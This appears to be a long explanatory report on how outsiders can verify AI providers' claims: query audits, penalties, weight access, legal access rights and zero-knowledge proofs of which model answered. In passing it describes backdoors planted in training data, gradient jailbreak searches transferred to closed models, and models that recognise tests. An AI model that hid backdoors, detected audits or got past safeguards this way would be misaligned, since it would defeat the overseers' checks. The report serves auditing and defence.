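Even honest replies to every possible prompt might not show how a developer made a model. For example, a toy network might multiply its input $x$ by one weight and then by another. Weights of 2 and 3 give $6x$, and so do weights of 1 and 6, so an outsider can't tell from queries which pair the network uses.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved something similar for neural networks in general. Any network has a counterpart of similar size that gives the same output for every input but doesn't change at all under gradient descent, the usual training method. A customer could never distinguish the two through queries alone, but would notice the difference immediately when trying to fine-tune them.

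Some facts about a model's history are never recorded in its weights. If a developer abandons nine training runs and releases the model from the tenth, outsiders can't determine from that model's replies how much computing power the other nine used. If staff review a dataset for dangerous material and remove nothing, the resulting model is the same as it would have been without the review.

Other parts of a model's history leave traces, such as a long memorised passage or slightly higher probabilities for text seen late in training. Queries can therefore establish some facts about that history, but an auditor can't assume that they will reveal evidence against every false claim about training.

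Training records can be misleading too. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes an employee who adds a backdoor to the training data and removes those examples after training. An auditor inspecting the dataset later would find nothing wrong, unless the developer had made a cryptographic commitment to the dataset's contents beforehand.

### Making cheating expensive

Auditors who can't prove that a provider is honest can still make cheating riskier. When researchers at West Virginia University measured Volkswagen emissions on the road, the cars' software had no laboratory test to recognise. One vehicle emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

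Auditors could test an API unannounced, through an ordinary customer account. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, say that regulatory practice currently requires auditors to notify platforms in advance, which gives a dishonest platform time to prepare. Dropping the notice would help a lot against a provider that has to change models by hand, but much less against one that screens every request automatically, because the account's payment details and network address could help identify the auditor. Anthropic says it used this sort of metadata to trace fraudulent accounts.

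The queries also have to look ordinary, and the auditor should keep the expected answers secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that if a platform knows which answers an auditor would find plausible, it can always choose a set that looks both honest and fair. How much disguising the queries helps depends on how often the provider cheats. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposed auditing system, assumes that the provider cheats on at least 10% of queries and can't tell the auditor from other users. If the auditor could also tell for certain whether each reply was genuine, 44 queries would give a 99% chance of catching at least one false reply. At a cheating rate of 0.1%, the auditor would need about 4,600 queries for the same chance.

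A regulator that can compel cooperation has another option, which is to hide the real test among many other questions. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, studied tests of whether a yes-or-no classifier treats two groups equally. In an ordinary audit with 400 queries split evenly between the groups, a provider can hide a gap of one percentage point by changing just two answers. The auditor's defence is to include $k$ questions whose true answers it already knows. If the provider alters $m$ of $n$ answers and fails to recognise a given check question with probability $u$, then

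$$P(\text{caught}) = 1-\left(1-\frac{um}{n}\right)^k$$

With two altered answers, 50 check questions and $u = 0.8$, the chance of catching the provider is only about 18%. Their protocol makes the provider answer a much larger set of questions and uses cryptography to hide which ones count, so the provider has to alter many more answers to be confident of passing.

This often roughly doubled the calculated chance of detection, but on one dataset with a small minority group the chance stayed very low even with 50 check questions. The calculation may also overstate the chance of detection, because the number of changes it uses would be enough to pass, but a provider that cheats carefully might need fewer.

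Pooling replies from real customers is probably the best query-based defence. The prompts are ordinary traffic, and a provider that doesn't know who is taking part has to treat every customer as a possible auditor. If 1,000 customers each contribute 1,000 independent replies and none contains a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of three in a million on the failure rate.

However, someone must be able to tell whether each reply contains a failure, and customers may not want to share their prompts. An average over the whole pool can hide cheating aimed at one small group, and participants may be dishonest. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) examines a platform that colludes with an auditor, who can submit false results to improve the total.

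Penalties can make up for a low chance of detection. If cheating saves a provider an amount $G$, the test has power $w$ and false positive rate $\alpha$, and the fine is $F$, then cheating costs more than it saves when

$$(w-\alpha)F > G$$

The false positive rate matters because an honest provider sometimes pays the fine too. If cheating saves $1 million and the test has 30% power and a 5% false positive rate, the fine has to exceed $4 million to deter cheating.

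Meta's response to two regulators shows how much penalties can matter. Drawing on internal documents, Reuters' *Meta created 'playbook' to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026) reports that Japanese regulators searched Meta's public ad library to see how well the company was tackling scams. Meta's staff worked out the search terms people used, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted suspicious ads from the library. Meta denies that this was misleading and says it also removed those ads from its platforms.

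Taiwan threatened a fine of $180,000 for every scam advertisement from an unverified advertiser. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's total profits there, and Meta rushed to verify its advertisers.

Taiwan's rule was easier to enforce than a promise about which model is answering, because a regulator who finds a scam advertisement can ask whether Meta verified the advertiser. If a provider can recognise every audit, $w$ equals $\alpha$ and no fine based on the test results will deter it. The same is true if a developer makes a false claim about training that cannot be detected from the model's replies. A fine can then deter the developer only if evidence might come from elsewhere, such as an employee or a regulator's demand for internal records.

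## When do auditors need the weights, and when do weights not help?

With a model's weights, an auditor can run the model without its filters, compare it exactly with other models and search it for failures more efficiently. But the weights don't record how the developer trained the model, and the copy an auditor inspects may not be the one customers use.

### The case for more access and the case for less

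Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who can only send queries has to guess which inputs will make the model fail, can't test it separately from its filters, and learns little about why it failed.

The best-supported argument for giving auditors the weights is that they make it easier to search for failures. Suppose an auditor adds 20 nonsense tokens to a harmful request and searches for a combination that makes the model comply. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 2 million ways to change one of the 20. An auditor with text-only access has to try changes one by one. With the weights, the auditor can calculate a gradient, which estimates in a single pass how much each change would help, and then try only the few hundred most promising. The estimates are rough because gradients describe tiny changes and swapping a token isn't tiny, but the auditor can repeat the process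 many times.

An API user can get some of this benefit from another model's weights. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running a gradient search on an open-weight model and trying the result on the closed one. Casper and colleagues also acknowledge that some query-only attacks are competitive against language models.

The auditor can also alter the model's internal activations directly, which may expose backdoors and other failures that are hard to trigger with text. If the model still behaves well, that is more reassuring than good replies to prompts alone. Misbehavior is harder to interpret, because there may be no real prompt that would put the model in that state.

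Interpretability tools, which are used to study how a model works internally, could provide another kind of evidence. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. With queries, an auditor can compare its replies to conservative and liberal users, but only in the conversations tried. With the weights, the auditor can train a simple classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. I doubt this test would often reassure anyone, though. A capable model has to keep track of what a user has said in order to hold a conversation, so the classifier will usually succeed whether or not the model flatters users.

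Cen and Alur ask how little access an auditor needs. They compare four things a developer could hand over: the training data, the training procedure, the architecture without its weights, and the finished model. Only the finished model shows how the system behaves. They liken query access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and also inspecting every component.

Audits through query access also expose few trade secrets and are cheap enough to repeat. Auditors can run the same test on every developer's model, even after a change of architecture. Cen and Alur's main example is a New York City law that requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. The auditor has to compare how often the tool selects candidates of different sexes and races, and the weights would add little to that comparison.

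The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Cen and Alur say that queries aren't always sufficient and can't reveal a developer's intentions, and Casper and colleagues count queries as a useful tool. They differ mainly in the kind of audit they consider. Cen and Alur start with a written requirement, such as a limit on the gap between two selection rates, and look for the least access that can test it. Casper and colleagues want to find failures that nobody has described yet, and more access nearly always helps with that. The first approach suits a claim about a model's refusal rate, but testing a claim that a model has no dangerous abilities requires the second.

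They also disagree about the risks of access. Cen and Alur treat the exposure of trade secrets as a reason to give auditors no more access than they need. Casper and colleagues think safeguards can reduce the risk of a leak to about the level that developers already accept from their own staff. Developers have an interest in this dispute too. In 2021, while lobbying the EU over its AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing.

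Query audits of AI may not reflect how the system would behave in practice if the provider recognises the auditor or the model detects the test. Cen and Alur are therefore wrong to write that such audits are guaranteed to reflect that behaviour, though they list manipulation as a problem for future work.

### What the weights add

Weights are most useful for checking identity claims. Two identical weight files run on the same code are the same model, and a computer can quickly check whether the files match. The files also make quantisation obvious, even the 8-bit kind that tests of replies barely detect. An auditor who has the original weights can repeat the rounding and check the result. For example, if a provider says it rounded every weight to the nearest 0.1, a weight of 0.58 should have become 0.6. If it is 0.7 in the provider's file, rounding can't explain the difference.

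Two different files can contain the same model. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the file but not the model's replies. A mismatch between files therefore doesn't prove that the models behave differently, although a match proves they are the same.

Weights also allow a direct test of descent. The auditor treats each model's weights as a long list of numbers, $a$ and $b$, and calculates their cosine similarity:

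$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

If fine-tuning changes the weights (3, −1, 2) to (3.1, −0.9, 2), the cosine similarity between the two lists is 0.999. For two unrelated lists of $n$ random numbers centred on zero, it is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.001 for a million weights. Even if heavy retraining lowered the similarity to 0.1, it would still be about a hundred times the typical value for random lists of that length. Real weights aren't perfectly random, so the auditor should also measure the similarity between some unrelated models.

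This test could have established that Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, whatever Cursor had called the model in its API requests. A developer who wanted to hide the connection could reorder the neurons, which would force the auditor to match them up again before comparing the models. The test can't detect distillation, which doesn't use the teacher's weights.

For claims about how a model was built, an auditor with the weights can count the parameters and read the hidden width from the matrix shapes. This gives the exact number of active parameters but not the number of training tokens, so the auditor still can't calculate the training compute.

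Weights also help auditors check safety claims. An auditor who has them can run the model without its filters and hidden system prompt to see whether the model itself refuses requests for malware. The auditor can also fine-tune the model to see how quickly it relearns a missing ability, although the DETER experiments showed that slow relearning doesn't prove that the developer left the data out of training. Access to a model's internals helped the AuditBench agent only modestly in finding hidden behaviours. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some simple networks can contain a backdoor that even someone with the weights can't find.

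### Training records, staff and servers

Weights help little with disputes about training data. With them, an auditor can measure the log-probability of any text, which most APIs don't allow, and so can run canary tests on any model. But the false positive rate of ordinary membership tests is still unknown.

An auditor who has the training data can search it for the disputed novel. Finding the novel settles the question. If it isn't there, the auditor still has to check whether the developer handed over all the data, for example by comparing the dataset with the logs of the program that collected it. A search can also turn up material the developer didn't know about. Casper and colleagues cite two studies that found overlooked hateful, sexual or child-abuse content in widely used training datasets.

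The training code shows what the developer rewarded. Around 2017, Facebook's system for ranking posts gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. According to Cen and Alur, this amplified emotional content, and the company's data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to include misinformation. Facebook didn't detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor with the ranking code could have seen the weighting years earlier and asked why it was there.

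The whistleblower's part in that case is also a good reason to talk to staff. Employees may know why a team dropped a dataset, or which training runs are missing from the official record. An auditor can interview them separately and include some questions whose answers can be checked against the logs.

Developers write their own records, so auditors need to check those records against each other. Suppose a log describes a training run of 10²⁵ operations on 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second. The run would take about 29 days, which should show up in electricity bills or cloud invoices. The auditor can also take two saved copies of the model from neighbouring points in the run, repeat the training between them on the logged data, and check whether the result is close to the later copy. A developer can easily write one false log, but would find it much harder to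 make the invoices, the saved copies and the staff's accounts all agree with it.

| Claim | Evidence beyond the weights | How a developer could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| We left this text out | Full dataset, collection logs | Hand over an incomplete dataset |
| We used this much compute | Training logs, invoices, saved copies | Leave out some of the runs |
| We trained the model this way | Code, sampled training examples, interviews | Show code that it didn't use |
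| Customers get this model | Routing rules, inspection of live servers | Switch models after the inspection |

The last row is a problem for any audit that takes place in a special room or on a special endpoint. But access to the weights gives the auditor something that outsiders otherwise lack for a closed model, which is a reference model that doesn't depend on the developer's own API. The auditor can then check the public service in three steps:

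1. Run the inspected weights with the developer's system prompt, filters and sampling settings, and save the replies to some ordinary prompts.
2. Send the same prompts to the public endpoint through an ordinary customer account, without notice.
3. Compare the two sets of replies with an equality test.

If the provider doesn't recognise the account, a difference suggests customers are getting something else. If the provider does recognise it, only inspecting the servers will help, and that covers only the machines and hours the inspector sees. Covering every reply would require a proof with each one.

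### Inspecting a model without taking a copy

Outside evaluators are usually short of time as well as access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that evaluators often have days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. The lowest, queries and minimal information, might be enough for a minor update. For models with a significant jump in ability, they suggest the middle level, which adds partial access to internals, such as log-probabilities, and substantial information about the model. The highest includes activations, gradients, fine-tuning and comprehensive information, and might suit a model whose release depends on the audit's results.

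Log-probabilities are probably the easiest improvement. They can reveal the model's hidden width, but a developer can address that risk with a confidentiality agreement. A fine-tuning interface lets auditors run relearning tests, though the developer can see their training examples.

Casper and colleagues describe a more flexible arrangement in which the auditor gets a mock model and mock data, writes tests for them, and submits the tests for the developer to run on the real ones. The auditor never handles the real weights. The weakness is that somebody has to make sure the developer uses the right model.

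Casper and colleagues warn that interfaces like these may let someone reconstruct the weights if they reveal the products of weights and activations. For example, if an activation of 2 multiplied by a hidden weight gives 6, the weight is 3. Sharing a small subset of the weights, however, is unlikely to be a serious security risk. The developer therefore needs a way to object to a particular request, and a third party has to decide whether the objection is justified.

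Auditors working in a secure room at the developer's offices can run almost any test, and the weights can stay on the developer's machines. Nuclear inspection is a precedent, with the International Atomic Energy Agency employing more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Tlaie and Farrell consider on-site inspection the safest format, but they think governments may refuse to admit foreign inspectors to sensitive AI facilities, since AI has no international body like the nuclear agency. Until one exists, they suggest voluntary visits.

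Tlaie and Farrell favoured remote inspection through secure enclaves, which are sealed areas of a processor that even the machine's operator can't look into. In 2025 they did not know whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. They judged homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data without decrypting it, to be far from ready for large language models.

The worst outcome would be theft of the weights, because a thief could remove the safety training and the developer could never get the copy back. The size of a frontier model offers some protection. At one byte per weight, a model as large as Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes. If the inspection system can send out only one megabyte per second, copying the model would take about 32 days, which gives the developer time to notice.

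Smaller secrets, such as how to get past a developer's filters, are harder to contain. An evaluator can remember them after leaving, and Charnock and colleagues point out that one who works for several developers might pass on ideas by accident. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a greater risk, since developers regularly recruit from competitors. That seems right for an auditor who works on the developer's premises and under its rules. Remote access is riskier because an attacker can target the auditor instead of the developer. Tlaie and Farrell list threats that include credentials left in an unsecured file and phishing for an evaluator's password.

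### Who has a legal right to access

As of December 2026, the only one of these rules that lets a public authority demand a model's weights is the EU AI Act.

| Rules | Who gets access | Access to what | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission and experts it appoints | Potentially everything the provider's staff can reach | August 2, 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Independent evaluators of companies that signed it | "Appropriate" access for the evaluation | Already in use |
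| California's SB 53 | No outside auditor | Published documents | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | No outside auditor | Published documents | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | An auditor whom the developer hires | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Audits from January 1, 2028 |

*Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model when the provider's documents aren't enough to judge whether it has complied, or when the office is investigating risks on a European scale. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies what the Commission can ask for, including the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model. The Commission can also make the provider turn off logging of the evaluators' activity, so the provider has less chance to learn the test prompts.

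The Commission can fine a provider that refuses access. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, did not change the August start date. It postponed the separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the amendments also gave the office sole responsibility for overseeing AI systems whose provider developed the underlying model. That could help with claims about filters and routing, which are part of the system rather than the model.

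So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent these formal requests on August 24. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more details about safety incidents. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) says the office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers only if those fail.

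These steps depend heavily on what the companies choose to disclose. In an open letter described by Uuk, three civil society groups point out that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and urge the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. Christoph also doubts that the office has enough staff, and notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models.

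Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, but Meta has not. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have independent evaluators assess their models, unless a model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed or the company can't find evaluators after a reasonable effort. The institute lists activations, gradients and model versions with the fewest safety measures as examples of suitable access.

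The code doesn't say exactly what "appropriate" access means. Charnock and colleagues think each of their three access levels matches one of the standards the code mentions. If they are right, a signatory could sometimes comply by offering little more than query access.

The American state laws give outsiders less. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says neither California nor New York requires independent audits. Both make large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's law also protects whistleblowers and New York's does not, so an employee who knows a claim about training is false has more protection in California. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, only each state's attorney general can enforce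 the California, New York and Illinois laws, so a customer can't sue under them to obtain records.

Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* says that neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer can't make payment depend on the results. The auditor must get unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version of the bill from before the governor signed it, lets the developer restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to work on its premises.

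These audits test whether a developer has met the law's requirements, including following its own safety framework. They don't automatically cover what text the developer trained on or which model answers customers. The public will see a summary and a redacted report. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the law gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted version.

The audits may also miss many current models. The same version of the bill defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If Kaplan is right that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer, those models fall outside the definition. Anthropic would still have to comply if it had trained one larger model and met the revenue threshold, but its framework would only have to cover its models above the compute threshold. Outsiders can't use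 queries to check the compute figures that determine which models those are.

None of these rules gives independent researchers a right of access, so they usually test models as ordinary customers. Providers' terms of service commonly forbid reverse engineering and bypassing safeguards, which can rule out jailbreaking a model or measuring its architecture. Carlini and colleagues had OpenAI's permission to recover the hidden width of its models, but researchers whose findings might embarrass a provider can't count on getting permission.

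Charnock and colleagues add that filters on a public product can hide what the model can do, and that rate limits can keep samples too small. In the earlier accuracy example, detecting a provider that sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model took about 7,700 questions. At 1,000 requests a day, that takes eight days, and the provider might update the model in that time. A researcher who opens more accounts to test faster will look a lot like someone distilling the model, and the provider can close all the accounts.

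## Can a provider prove which model answered without revealing its weights?

A provider can prove which model answered without revealing its weights, but only for one large open-weight model, slowly, and for short texts. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how a provider commits to a model and then proves that each reply came from it. Statistical tests fail when a provider recognises the auditor and switches models, but each proof applies to a specific reply, regardless of who asked.

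The process has four steps:

1. The provider runs its weights through a public procedure that produces a short value, the commitment, and publishes it. Finding a second set of weights with the same commitment is infeasible, so the provider can't change the weights later without changing the commitment.
2. A customer sends a prompt and receives a reply.
3. The provider records the calculation that led to the reply and builds a proof from it.
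4. The customer's software takes the commitment, the prompt, the reply and the proof, and accepts or rejects them.

If $c$ is the commitment, $x$ the prompt and $y$ the reply, the provider proves that

$$\text{there are } W \text{ and } r \text{ such that } \mathrm{Com}(W, r) = c \ \text{ and } \ f_W(x) = y$$

Here $W$ stands for the hidden weights and $f_W$ for the model that uses them. The provider mixes the random numbers $r$ into the commitment so that nobody can use it to test guesses about the weights.

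### Proving something without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green, have different colours. The friend hides the balls behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. She then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and would get through 20 rounds only about once in a million tries. After 20 correct answers, the friend is convinced that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is red.

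A proof about a language model uses random questions too, but they concern the model's arithmetic. Most of that arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and checking a product takes much less work than computing it. If a provider claims that $AB = C$, a checker can pick a random list of numbers $v$ and test whether

$$A(Bv) = Cv$$

Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&3\end{pmatrix}, \qquad AB = \begin{pmatrix}4&6\\10&12\end{pmatrix}$$

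and suppose the provider falsely claims that the last entry is 13. With $v = (5, 7)$, the left side is (62, 134) and the right side is (62, 141), which exposes the error. If the checker draws each number in $v$ from a billion possibilities, a false product passes at most once in a billion tries. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the test takes about 50 million multiplications, while computing the product the ordinary way takes 69 billion.

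This checker sees both matrices. In a zero-knowledge proof, the provider instead answers the random questions itself, ties the answers to its commitment, and masks them so they don't reveal the weights. The questions come from a hash, a scrambled digest of what the provider has already fixed, so the provider can't choose easy ones and the customer doesn't have to take part. Cryptographers call a short proof of this kind a zkSNARK.

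### FlashProve

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source zkSNARK system for language models. Its researchers tested it on a public 4-bit version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the provider needs about 39 minutes to commit to the weights and can then use that preparation for roughly 16 million requests. The customer downloads about 6.5 MB once, plus a 19 MB proof for each request. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one, with no GPU.

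Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 17 billion of its parameters on each token. FlashProve saves a great deal of work by proving only the calculations the model performed. But a dishonest provider could then run the wrong expert, so the proof must also show that the model used the right experts. It does this without revealing which ones, as 孙 (2026) explains in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*. FlashProve doesn't hide the model's architecture.

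Anthropic's headline speed is about 110 tokens per second on one H100, a data-centre GPU, counting every token in each 1,024-token request, including the prompt. In the main test, each proof checked only the first output token after the prompt. The GPU produced 24 proofs in about 223 seconds, or one checked output token every nine seconds. Sun also reports a test that checked every token of the reply, which took no measurably longer and covered about 39 reply tokens per second. The extra checks add little computation because the model calculates scores for the next token at every position when it processes the finished text.

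Checking the whole reply matters because different models often choose the same token. Suppose a provider substitutes a cheaper model that agrees with the committed model on 80% of tokens. The substitute would pass a proof of a single token 80% of the time. If the proof covered 50 tokens and agreement on each token were independent, it would pass about once in 70,000 tries.

An earlier open-source system, VerInf, had also produced a proof for Maverick. 孙 gives the figures for both:

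| | FlashProve | VerInf |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware for making the proof | One H100 and 24 CPU cores | One DGX Spark, a small desktop machine |
| Tokens processed | 1,024 | 1,000 |
| Time to make one proof | 58 seconds, or about 9 in a batch of 24 | 14.3 hours |
| Size of the proof | About 19 MB | 93.6 GB |
| Time to check it | About 17 seconds | 17.7 hours on 20 CPU cores |

The hardware explains some of the difference in speed, but not why FlashProve's proof is about 5,000 times smaller. Few customers would have checked VerInf's proof, because checking it took longer than making it.

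### Why providers don't yet attach proofs

Producing a proof takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as normal prefill, the stage in which a model reads its input. Writing a reply usually takes more GPU time per token than reading a prompt, so the multiple would probably be lower for requests with long replies.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic presents FlashProve to verify AI models* (2026) lists several other limits. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, prompt included, which rules out most coding sessions and long documents. It works only with greedy decoding, whereas commercial services usually pick tokens partly at random. To cover random choices, a provider would also have to prove that it hadn't redrawn random numbers until it got a reply it liked.

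FlashProve also uses integer arithmetic, while GPUs normally run language models in floating-point arithmetic, rounding as they go. When two tokens are almost tied, the integer and floating-point versions of a model may choose different ones. An honest provider that served the floating-point version then couldn't prove that the model produced the reply. It could avoid this by serving the integer version, but customers might not want it.

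The start-up Attestable announced a system in August with a 16,000-token window, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. Attestable reports a speed of 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model than Maverick, but it released nothing that would let outsiders repeat the test. If Attestable's results hold up, FlashProve's short window is a limit of that prototype, not of the whole approach.

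Customers also have to trust the software that checks the proofs. The FlashProve team wrote one checker in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and proved that it accepts only statements covered by the system's security theorem. Customers would normally use a faster C++ checker, which gave the same result as the Lean checker on every test proof, but nobody has proved that it always will. Pogorelec adds that the team doesn't promise that its paper, its Lean protocol and its running code all match. A bug in the C++ checker could cause it to accept a false proof, and a bug in the provider's software might leak information about the weights.

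### Proving only some replies

A provider could use less GPU time by proving only a small sample of replies. At 72 times the normal GPU time per proved reply, proving one reply in 1,000 would add about 7% to total GPU time. FlashProve makes its proofs after the model has replied, so a customer could choose which replies to challenge after receiving them. If 1% of replies came from a substitute model and none of those could be given a valid proof, 300 random challenges would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one. The provider would have to keep records of every request, and the customer would have to treat a missing proof as a failure.

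*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) suggests that regulators could query a service anonymously, demand proofs and penalise failures. The regulator must stay anonymous because a provider that recognised it could use the promised model for the regulator's queries, prove those replies truthfully, and still send everyone else to a cheaper model. Letting ordinary customers demand proofs avoids this problem because they check the replies they paid for.

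A proof that arrives after the reply is less useful against an attacker who has broken into the server. By the time the proof fails, the customer may already have run malicious code from the reply.

### Cheaper checks and whom they require customers to trust

A provider can use trusted hardware to prove which model is running, while the model runs at close to its normal speed. The processor contains a secret signing key from its manufacturer. When the server starts, the processor computes a hash of the software being loaded, and that software can compute a hash of the weights. The processor signs a report containing both hashes, and the customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. The report must also cover the key that encrypts the customer's connection, or the provider could show a report from one machine and answer from another.

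Cai and colleagues favour trusted hardware over tests of outputs, although it works only if providers adopt it. The customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the software named in the hardware's report, and has to rely on the chip to withstand a provider who can open the server. In 2025 researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that used a device costing less than $1,000, fitted between processor and memory, to extract signing keys from Intel hardware. An attacker with such a key can forge reports. Trusted hardware is therefore better protection against a hacked server or a careless host than against a provider determined to cheat.

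Compact activation records are another option. TOPLOC, which the company Prime Intellect released in 2025, records the largest values in the model's final hidden vectors while it writes a reply. Someone with a copy of the weights then runs the prompt and reply through the model and compares the results with the record. Ordinary rounding differences barely change the recorded values, but a different model, prompt or numerical precision changes them much more. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the record takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full vectors.

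This checking takes much less computation than generating the reply, because the model can process all the finished text at once. But a cheating provider could use the same shortcut by having a small model write the reply, then running the genuine model over it once to get a valid record. So the checker should also test whether the genuine model would plausibly have chosen those tokens.

A checker who has a reference copy of the model doesn't need records and can re-run a sample of requests. Rounding differences keep the results from matching word for word, so the checker can instead use the reference copy to score the provider's reply, as in the rank-based test described earlier. *VeriLLM* (2025) discusses a related approach, in which several operators answer the same request and compare results, but finds that both this approach and cryptographic proofs have serious practical limits. Having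 several operators repeat every request multiplies the computation required, and operators who collude can agree on a false answer.

| Method | Whom or what the customer trusts | Who needs the weights | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography and the checking software | Only the provider | 70 to 95 times the GPU time |
| Trusted hardware | The chip's manufacturer, its physical security and the measured software | Only the provider | Special hardware |
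| Activation record | Whoever checks the record | Provider and checker | One quick pass over each checked reply |
| Re-running a sample | Whoever holds the reference copy | Provider and checker | Running the model again on the sample |

Customers of an open-weight model can run the checks in the last two rows themselves. For a closed model, the developer would have to give its weights to a third party to run them. Zero-knowledge proofs and trusted hardware avoid that disclosure.

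*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) bases its checks on methods that let a provider run a model without seeing the customer's text. These checks were about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, but they offer weaker guarantees. The underlying privacy methods also add a lot of computation, so the approach mainly suits customers who already want their prompts kept secret.

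### Connecting an audit to the model customers use

A valid proof shows only that the committed weights produced the reply. A provider could commit to a cheap model under an expensive model's name and still give a valid proof for every reply. If the model is open-weight, anyone can check the commitment by repeating the procedure on the published weights, as long as the host reveals the random numbers it used. For a closed model, someone has to establish that the commitment matches a model whose properties they have tested.

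Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that evaluators could use such proofs to confirm that they are testing the model customers get. An audit could work like this:

1. The developer publishes a commitment before the audit starts.
2. The auditor runs the tests and demands proofs for the replies. An auditor with access to the weights could recompute the commitment instead.
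3. The auditor publishes the results together with the commitment.
4. Customers challenge some of their own replies and check the proofs against the same commitment.

If the developer gives the auditor one model and customers another, the customers' proofs will fail, even if the developer knows who the auditor is. The developer also can't update the weights silently, because new weights need a new commitment, which the old audit doesn't cover. A service that openly sends some requests to a fallback model could publish a commitment for each model and prove each reply against the commitment for the model that produced it.

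The arrangement fixes the model's weights but not its system prompt or any filters outside it. A provider might add one hidden system prompt for customers and another for the auditor. FlashProve's checker needs the model's full input, so the provider would have to disclose the hidden text or extend the proof to cover a commitment to it. Filters would also have to be disclosed or covered by the proof.

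The proof does not improve the audit. If a model recognises tests or has a backdoor that the auditor missed, its replies will still come with valid proofs. The commitment also does not show which data or methods produced the weights.

Anthropic suggests that regulators could use proofs of inference to check that a company's chips were serving customers and not training a stronger model. 孙 points out that such proofs show the reported work took place but do not rule out training on other chips at the same time.

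### Proofs about training

A developer could in principle prove how it trained a model by committing to the starting weights, the data and every intermediate version. In the simplest form of training, each step changes the weights by

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, g(W_t, D_t)$$

where $D_t$ is the batch of training data, $g$ is the gradient and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The developer would prove that each step followed this rule, so that the proofs formed a chain from the starting weights to the finished model. With a commitment to the whole dataset, it could also prove that a particular passage was not in it, without showing anyone the rest.

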